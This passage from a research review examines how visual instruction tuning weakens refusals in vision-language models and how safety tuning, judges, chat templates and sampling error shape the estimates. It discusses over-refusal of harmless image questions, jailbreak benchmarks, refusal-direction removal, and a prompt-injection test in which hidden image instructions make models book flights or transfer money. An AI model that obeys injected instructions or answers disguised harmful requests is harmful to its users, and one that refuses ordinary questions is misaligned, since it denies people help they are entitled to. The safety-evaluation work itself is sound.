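| Yi-VL-6B | 93.5 → 3.6 | 99.6 → 3.2 | 58.5 → 33.0 | 4.8 → 10.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral-7B) | 99.9 → 2.6 | 100 → 0 | 41.5 → 34.5 | 5.2 → 8.8 |

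Training the models to refuse harmless medical questions made them refuse almost every harmful request in the two image tests, but helped much less on text. It also made them refuse ordinary questions about images. On 1,000 such questions from MMInstruct, another image dataset, the 7B model refused 11.6% and the 13B model 14.1%. Neither had refused any before, and the same models tuned on VLGuard refused at most 1%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned to refuse requests for image descriptions, which are common in LLaVA-Med. The models refused fewer of the harmless XSTest prompts than the VLGuard versions, which refused 12 to 23%, but XSTest contains no images and all the new refusals were about images.

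The scoring is also biased in favour of this remedy, because any answer without a stock refusal phrase counts as harmful and the models learned one of those phrases in training.

### The share of refusals needed

The researchers tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B five times, with more refusals in the training data each time, to find out how many were necessary. Smaller shares of refusals helped on MM-SafetyBench but did little for FigStep, while a share of 28.57% was enough for both.

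They also repeated LLaVA-1.5's full visual instruction tuning, starting from Vicuna-7B, with added refusals equal to 2% or 5% of the original dataset. This is a better test of cause because it changes the suspected factor, the training data, during the tuning that reduces safety. Adding refusals lowered the harmful-response rate on MM-SafetyBench from 96.4% for the standard model to 58.9% with 2% refusals and 60.1% with 5%, but the rate on FigStep stayed above 99%. Raising the share of refusals from 2% to 5% brought no further benefit.

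Wang and colleagues conclude that the proportion of refusals matters more than their number. Two percent of LLaVA's mixture is about 13,000 examples, more than six times the 2,000 that worked in the shorter runs. But the shorter runs also used LoRA, a learning rate ten times as high and three passes through the data instead of one, so the difference can't be attributed to the proportion alone.

### Whether safety was lost or obscured

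The argument that the models' safety was "obscured" is based on how selectively they refused. Wang and colleagues reason that a model unable to recognize harm would refuse at about the rate found in its training data. With 28.57% refusals in that data, it would still answer around 70% of the harmful requests, and its scores on ordinary image questions would fall by 15 to 20%. Instead, the 7B model refused at least 94% of the requests in both harmful image tests, and its scores on two ordinary tests changed by about 2 points at most. They infer that the model could already recognize harmful requests and only needed some refusals in its training data to start refusing them.

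Instead of refusing at random, the model could have learned to refuse whenever an image or question looked unlike LLaVA's usual examples. Medical scans and pictures of written instructions both look unlike those examples. This would also explain why the 7B model refused only 0.1% of questions from LLaVA's own data but 11.6% of those from MMInstruct.

A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers attached refusals to questions from LLaVA's own data, so a question's source no longer indicated whether to refuse or answer it. Harmful-response rates still fell, but less than with the medical questions, and accuracy on science questions dropped by around 15%. The apparent ability to separate harmful from harmless requests therefore depended partly on where the refusals came from.

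FigStep can't show whether a model refuses because of what a picture says, since all its pictures come with the same written request to fill in an empty list. A model that learned to refuse that one request would score 0% without reading any of the pictures. In the published examples, both LLaVA-1.5 models refuse to list signs of arthritis, a request most people would consider harmless. Testing the models on pictures of recipes or packing lists in the same format would show how much of the improvement is blanket refusal.

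There is better evidence that the models recognised at least some of the harm. When asked how to carry out an activity named only in a picture, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused and correctly explained that buying illegal drugs has legal consequences. The training refusals contained no such explanations. But the model gave its reason after it began to refuse, so the reason may not have caused the refusal. Yi-VL and LLaVA-NeXT often gave poor reasons even when they refused appropriately.

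Research on text models also makes it plausible that the knowledge survives. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed their internal judgement of harmfulness. Harmless visual tuning might damage that judgement even less. But a model that recognises harm and answers anyway has still lost part of its safety training, so "obscured" describes the recognition better than the behaviour. To test whether the refusals were recovered or newly learned, researchers could train a VLM whose backbone had never had safety training on the same 2,000 medical refusals. If it became nearly as safe, the original safety training would explain little of the improvement.

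### Safety tuning with text or images

If visual tuning leaves the knowledge of harm intact, safety tuning on text might be enough to restore refusals on images. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li et al., 2025) compared text-based safety tuning with tuning on VLGuard. Both used about 2,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless examples. Every example in the text version came with a black image, so the data was not strictly text-only. The text version also changed only the backbone, while the VLGuard version changed the projector as well.

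MSSBench, one of their tests, pairs the same innocent-sounding request with images that make it either safe or dangerous to answer. The model should help in the first case and warn the user in the second. The results below are percentages:

| Model and tuning | FigStep, harmful answers | MSSBench safe, correct | MSSBench unsafe, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0 | 99.7 | 2.7 |
| With text and black images | 3.6 | 98.3 | 3.3 |
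| With VLGuard | 0 | 95.3 | 10.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 38.8 | 99.7 | 3.0 |
| With text and black images | 30.6 | 99.3 | 1.0 |
| With VLGuard | 0 | 63.3 | 60.3 |
| With VLGuard and reasoned answers | 0.6 | 88.3 | 35.4 |

Text tuning almost eliminated harmful FigStep answers in LLaVA but helped InternVL much less. It did not help either model on MSSBench, where the danger is visible only in the image. A third model, Qwen2-VL-7B, still answered 18.8% of FigStep requests after text tuning. Its published rate before tuning, 58.53%, is probably a copying error, since it matches the model's score on a general image test and no whole number of FigStep's 500 pictures gives that percentage.

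VLGuard tuning seems to have made InternVL better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, although Ding and colleagues argue that it made the model refuse indiscriminately. A model that refused both kinds of request equally often would have two MSSBench scores adding up to 100. InternVL's scores add up to 102.7 before tuning and 123.7 after. Tuning on answers that reasoned about the danger before declining gave a total of 123.8. Those answers made the model more willing to help without improving this measure of how well it told safe and unsafe requests apart.

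Some of the refusals still depended little on what the picture showed. After VLGuard tuning, Qwen2-VL refused 17.6% of MSSBench's safe requests without an image, 32.6% with the related image and 42.2% with a white one. InternVL's refusal rates followed the same order, at 38.0%, 42.5% and 48.7%. Before tuning, both models had handled over 99% of these requests correctly with the related images. Adding an image, even a blank one, can therefore raise refusals, which is the opposite of the answering habit suspected in LLaVA.

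Over-refusal was severe on MOSSBench, a set of 300 harmless image questions that look risky. InternVL refused 5.7% of them before tuning, 26.7% after text tuning and 87.3% after VLGuard tuning. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result for a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, whose refusal rate on this test rose from 21% to 95% after VLGuard tuning.

Chen and colleagues traced such refusals to superficial wording. Their VLGuard-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 0.2% of VLGuard's harmful requests and refused only 4.5% of its harmless ones, but its refusal rate on harmless questions from another dataset rose from 14.7% to 68.7%. Small changes in phrasing could make the model answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. Chen and colleagues also tried unlearning, which trains a model away from harmful content. One version cut the harmful-response rate to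 1.3%, but 94% of its replies were irrelevant and fewer than 5% were refusals. A low harmful-response rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that refusals have returned.

Unlearning can also work without images. *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024) applied it to VLMs using only text, and Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, tried the same approach on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, a VLM with cross-attention layers. They trained LoRA adapters on each backbone to refuse instead of giving harmful answers. All three models then answered fewer than 5% of FigStep requests, but up to 58 to 69% of the suppressed behaviour came back when the researchers wrote harmful requests into pictures in a wider range of styles.

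### Training the backbone with and without the projector

Ding and colleagues changed the data and the trained parts together. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPA-VL*, kept the data fixed. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 30,000 pairs of better and worse answers to questions about images, updating either the backbone alone or the backbone and projector. They used two methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and a reinforcement-learning method called PPO. HarmEval is their own set of 265 harmful image questions, and the figures are harmful-response rates in percent:

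| Training | MM-SafetyBench average | HarmEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 44.2 |
| DPO, backbone only | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| DPO, backbone and projector | 0.6 | 0 |
| PPO, backbone only | 0.9 | 0 |
| PPO, backbone and projector | 0.7 | 0 |

Changing the backbone alone produced almost all the improvement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training the projector helps the model detect harmful content in images, but the evidence is weak, with a DPO difference of three answers on HarmEval. They also did not train the projector alone, so the results can't show whether a developer could restore refusals with the backbone frozen.

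### Harmless instructions rendered as images

In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) taught models to follow instructions written in images, using harmless examples instead of the refusals added in the safety-tuning experiments. They turned 12,379 ordinary text instructions, none of them attacks, into images and tuned three open models to carry them out. They trained LoRA additions to the backbone and froze the encoder and the adapter.

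They then tested prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material a model is asked to process. Each model had to summarise a document shown as an image and answer questions about it, while a hidden instruction told it to use an unrelated tool, for example to book a flight or transfer money. After tuning, the models obeyed the hidden instruction 13 to 19 percentage points more often.

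This measures obedience to injected instructions rather than refusal of harmful requests. Booking a flight is harmless, and the failure is that the user never asked for it. Before tuning, VLMs tend to obey injected instructions less when they arrive as images, but images often weaken refusals of harmful requests. So the result can't be added to estimates of safety loss.

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that harmless tuning can change how a backbone responds to image content without any change to the encoder or adapter. It is less clear whether the images were essential because, as they note, they did not tune a matching model on the same instructions as text or test the tuned models on injections delivered as text. The tuned models' greater tendency to follow injected instructions might therefore reflect a general increase in instruction-following.

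### From a working remedy to a cause

If adding refusals makes a model safer, that does not prove that their absence caused the original loss of safety. InstructBLIP's backbone was frozen during visual tuning, so changes to the backbone's weights can't have caused the model's harmful answers. Yet Balaji and colleagues greatly reduced those answers on FigStep by training the backbone to refuse. Added refusals can evidently repair a loss caused by visual tuning or compensate for a weakness that was there from the start.

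Correcting LLaVA's hidden states while it runs also restores many refusals, without changing the training data. Lee and colleagues restored them by adding safety examples during or after visual tuning. Since several different remedies work, the success of any one of them doesn't establish what caused the loss of refusals.

The run with 2% refusals during visual tuning is stronger evidence, but it is ambiguous in the same way. Its 37-point benefit on MM-SafetyBench could mean that the refusals prevented damage from the tuning, or that they taught Vicuna to handle images it had never been able to handle safely. Testing Vicuna with the first-stage projector would help distinguish these explanations, because a rate already near 96% would mean that the refusals added protection that was missing from the start.

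## How test prompts, judges and chat templates change the estimate

Two groups measured the weight effect for the same pair of models, Vicuna-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, on text alone, and their estimates differ by 44 percentage points. Zong and colleagues found that the harmful-response rate on AdvBench rose from 3.3% to 6.5%. Lee and colleagues found a rise from 11.6% to 58.7% on SorryBench and WildJailbreak combined.

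Training differences probably don't explain the gap. Zong and colleagues tested the released LLaVA-1.5-7B. Lee and colleagues describe their model as retrained, but its scores match those they list for the released one exactly. If both groups tested the same weights, the whole gap comes from how they measured safety. Such gaps are common, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates are unsound.

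### Plain and disguised requests

The harmful requests in AdvBench are direct, while about 88% of Lee and colleagues' average comes from WildJailbreak's disguised requests. They don't publish separate scores for Vicuna, but their published averages imply that its WildJailbreak rate rose by at least about 40 points, even if its SorryBench rate rose from 0 to 100%.

Llama-2-Chat's score rose 20 points on SorryBench and 47 on WildJailbreak. Both tests used the same models and judge, so the prompts account for the 27-point difference. Weighting the two tests equally would have given an average rise of 33 points instead of 44.

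Even undisguised requests can give a much higher estimate. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on OpenOrca, an open recreation of Microsoft's Orca data. With the same template and judge, the harmful-response rate rose from 0.2% to 2.1% on AdvBench, but from 2.75% to 36.25% on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 equally direct requests. Lyu and colleagues chose DirectHarm4's four categories because tuned models often comply with requests in them, so the set overstates the typical damage. But testing on AdvBench alone would have missed nearly all of the damage. The near-zero AdvBench rates that Kim and colleagues found after tuning on Orca may therefore be partly due to the choice of test.

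A floor effect explains a smaller part of the gap. Vicuna refuses almost everything on AdvBench, so its rate of harmful answers starts near zero, where even a large relative increase adds few percentage points. Tuning roughly doubled the odds of a harmful answer on AdvBench. Doubling the odds from Lee and colleagues' starting rate of 11.6% would give a tuned rate of about 21%, still far below 58.7%.

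The choice of prompts also limits how much of the loss can appear as an image effect. On AdvBench, the tuned model answers 6.5% of requests without an image, so adding one could raise the rate by up to 93 points. On Lee and colleagues' text prompts, an image could raise it by at most 41 points. Researchers testing the same model will therefore tend to attribute the loss to the images if they use plain requests and to the weights if they use jailbreak prompts.

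### Keyword counts and safety classifiers

Zong and colleagues counted answers without a refusal phrase, whereas Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard 3. This difference matters little at AdvBench's low rates. When Zong and colleagues rescored their answers with the original Llama-Guard, the rise was 4.4 points instead of 3.2.

At higher rates, the judge matters more. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight judges to the same 2,080 answers to AdvBench requests. They had attacked two chat models in two ways, either adding an optimised string to the request, which seldom worked, or removing the refusal direction from the model's hidden states, which usually did. These are the harmful-response rates in percent:

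| Attack and model | Refusal phrases | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Added string, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Added string, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Direction removed, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 76.5 | 91.2 |
| Direction removed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 83.1 | 96.3 |

The phrase count is probably lower in the last two rows because its list of 37 phrases includes "never" and "is not", which also appear often in compliant answers. Counting phrases might therefore have lowered Lee and colleagues' 58.7%, but a difference of 13 to 15 points would leave most of the gap. Counting phrases could distort the split between causes more seriously. If a VLM answers few requests as text and most of them with an image, the count will underestimate only the second rate and make the image effect look smaller.

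The choice of judge can change which model appears safer. On the added-string attack, the harmful-response rates for Llama-2 and Llama-3 were 4.4% and 1.9% according to the HarmBench classifier, 3.5% and 7.7% according to OpenAI's moderation tool, and 4.2% and 5.0% according to Wan's own labels. The moderation tool flagged 34 Llama-3 answers that Wan did not count as harmful, and 32 of those contained a refusal phrase.

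The estimate also depends on the scoring cutoff. With one judge that scores harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as harmful and 1.3% when only fives did. Qi and colleagues count only fives, so their estimates might have been higher with a looser cutoff.

Llama Guard 3 takes only the text of the question and answer as input, so it should miss some harmful answers on SIUO, where the harm also depends on the image. Yet Lee and colleagues report a harmful-answer rate of 96.0% on this test for their Llama-based VLM. The answers may have been harmful from the text alone, or the judge may have flagged harmless ones. Human labels for a sample of the answers would show which.

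Incoherent answers can also inflate the rate, as meaningless replies did for Vishnubhotla and colleagues. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) recommends a second judge that checks whether the answer carries out the request. This check is especially important for a frozen backbone with a poorly trained adapter. If the model's answers become incoherent only when it receives an image, a safety classifier's results may show an image effect even though the model gave no usable harmful help.

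### Chat templates and system prompts

A chat template is the fixed text that surrounds the user's request, including the markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. It may also contain a system prompt. Lyu and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a minimal chat template. They then tested the original and tuned models on DirectHarm4 with five templates. The tuned rates are averages over three training runs, and all figures are percentages except the rise, which is in points:

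| Template used in the test | Original | Tuned | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, without chat markers | 11.75 | 34.08 | 22.3 |
| Alpaca wording, without chat markers | 16.25 | 33.50 | 17.3 |
| Minimal, with chat markers | 2.75 | 11.00 | 8.3 |
| Alpaca wording, with chat markers | 4.75 | 20.50 | 15.8 |
| Chat markers and Llama 2's safety prompt | 0.00 | 1.08 | 1.1 |

The same change in weights therefore produces estimates ranging from 1 to 22 points. Using different templates for the two models makes the comparison less reliable. The rise is 20.5 points when the original model has the safety prompt and the tuned one has the Alpaca chat template, but it is smaller when both models have the same template, whichever of the two it is. Zong and colleagues' comparison of Llama-2-Chat with MiniGPT-v2 could contain this error, because the two models may have had different system prompts.

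The template can change the direction of the effect. After tuning on the same mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 27.25% to 22.75% with the minimal template but rose from 0.75% to 4.50% with the safety prompt.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that tuning does the most damage when the test uses the training template. The Llama model they tuned with the safety prompt answered 18.08% of requests when that prompt was present and 6.83% with the minimal chat template. There are exceptions, as the model in the table did worse with the Alpaca wording than with its own training template. Still, the pattern supports the idea that LLaVA learned to answer when an image is present. A text-only test departs from LLaVA's usual training format, and adding a picture restores it, so some of the damage from tuning could appear to be an effect of the image. However, image vectors differ from template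 text, so the analogy needs a direct test.

The language of the prompts can also change the estimate. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* describes tuning Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models on harmless data in nine languages. Measured safety depended heavily on both the tuning language and the test language, and compliance with adversarial prompts rose fourfold in some settings.

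### A baseline that refuses too much

A model that refuses many harmless requests will also refuse many harmful ones, whether or not it recognises the harm. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-Chat refused 68% of the harmless XSTest prompts, and the VLM made from it refused 19.6%. The odds of answering a harmless prompt therefore rose 8.7-fold, while the odds of a harmful answer rose 5.1-fold on SorryBench and 11.3-fold on WildJailbreak.

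The SorryBench rise could thus come entirely from the loss of a general tendency to refuse. The larger WildJailbreak factor suggests that the model also became worse at resisting disguised requests. The comparison is rough because the harmless prompts don't match the harmful ones and are scored differently. The loss of a general tendency to refuse can't explain the 47-point rise for Vicuna, whose refusals of harmless prompts barely changed in the same tests.

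Over-refusal in the original model lowers H(original, text), which makes the total loss larger. Studies that count the change in weights first attribute all of that extra loss to the weight effect, even if adding an image would also have removed the needless refusals. Testing harmless prompts in all four cells would show how much of each effect reflects a general change in how often the model answers.

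### Variation between training runs

Most estimates of the weight effect come from a single training run. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much the result varies across repeated runs. They used LoRA to tune Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on 14,624 examples from either Dolly or Alpaca. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five random seeds and saved the model after each of five epochs, which gave 100 checkpoints. Another 50 came from tuning Llama on its own answers. They then gave every model the 440 SorryBench requests twice, at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token, and at 0.7, where it sometimes picks others.

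Fraser and colleagues found that tuning on the original answers substantially raised the harmful-response rate for both models and both datasets despite random variation, but the size of the increase was less certain. The widest range across seeds was 73% to 82%, for Llama after four epochs on Dolly at temperature 0.7. The higher temperature also raised Llama's average rate but had no clear effect on Mistral's. Even when they retested a single tuned model without retraining it, its score varied more than the original model's did.

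The 9-point range may not apply to LLaVA. The paper calls both models instruction-tuned, but it links to the versions released without instruction tuning, which may have refused few prompts to begin with. Lyu and colleagues found less variation in Llama-2-Chat, where the 11% rate in the table had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across three seeds. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 9-point range would be three times the AdvBench rise and about half the 17-point rise that Zong and colleagues found on XSTest. Testing the released weights on more prompts would improve the estimate for that model, but only retraining can show what the LLaVA recipe usually does.

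### Sampling error on 200 prompts

The XSTest result also depends on which prompts happen to be in the test. Vicuna-7B answered 19 of the 200 harmful prompts (9.5%) and LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 53 (26.5%). If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] = √[(0.095 × 0.905 + 0.265 × 0.735)/200] = 0.037

The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed 17 points, runs from 9.7 to 24.3. The weight effect on such prompts is clearly above zero, but its size is uncertain, with the upper bound about two and a half times the lower.

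Vicuna-13B answered 5.5% of the same prompts, and the LLaVA-1.5-13B that Zong and colleagues retrained on cleaned data answered 6.5%. The 1-point difference has a standard error of 2.4 points and a 95% interval from −3.7 to 5.7 points. The result is therefore compatible with the weight change having no effect, slightly improving safety, or raising the answer rate by more than the 4.5 points measured before cleaning.

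Both calculations ignore the fact that the two models in each pair received the same prompts. Some prompts are easy for any model to refuse and others are hard, and a paired test removes this shared variation by counting only the prompts on which the models differ. Let b be the number that only the tuned model answered and c the number that only the original answered. The difference is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

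√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

If LLaVA-1.5-7B answered all 19 prompts that Vicuna answered and 34 more, b is 34, c is 0 and the interval narrows to between 11.8 and 22.2 points. If LLaVA instead refused ten of those 19 but still answered 53 prompts in total, b is 44, c is 10 and the interval runs from 10.2 to 23.8 points. Researchers could settle which interval applies by releasing both models' results for each prompt.

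Pairing the 13B models' responses by prompt still can't establish that tuning had an effect. In the case most favorable to finding one, the models differ on only two prompts, both of which only the tuned model answered. If tuning had no effect, two differences would still go in the same direction half the time. The exact McNemar test, which Wan and colleagues used to compare attacks on the same requests, is based on this reasoning.

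Estimating an interaction requires even more prompts, because it combines the errors of four rates. With the invented rates used at the start (5, 20, 25 and 60%) and 200 prompts, the 20-point interaction has a 95% interval of 9 to 31 points if the errors in the four rates are independent. Halving that margin would take about 800 prompts, though using paired results could reduce the number. These intervals reflect only the chance selection of similar prompts. Switching from XSTest to WildJailbreak, or changing the judge or template, can change the estimate by much more.
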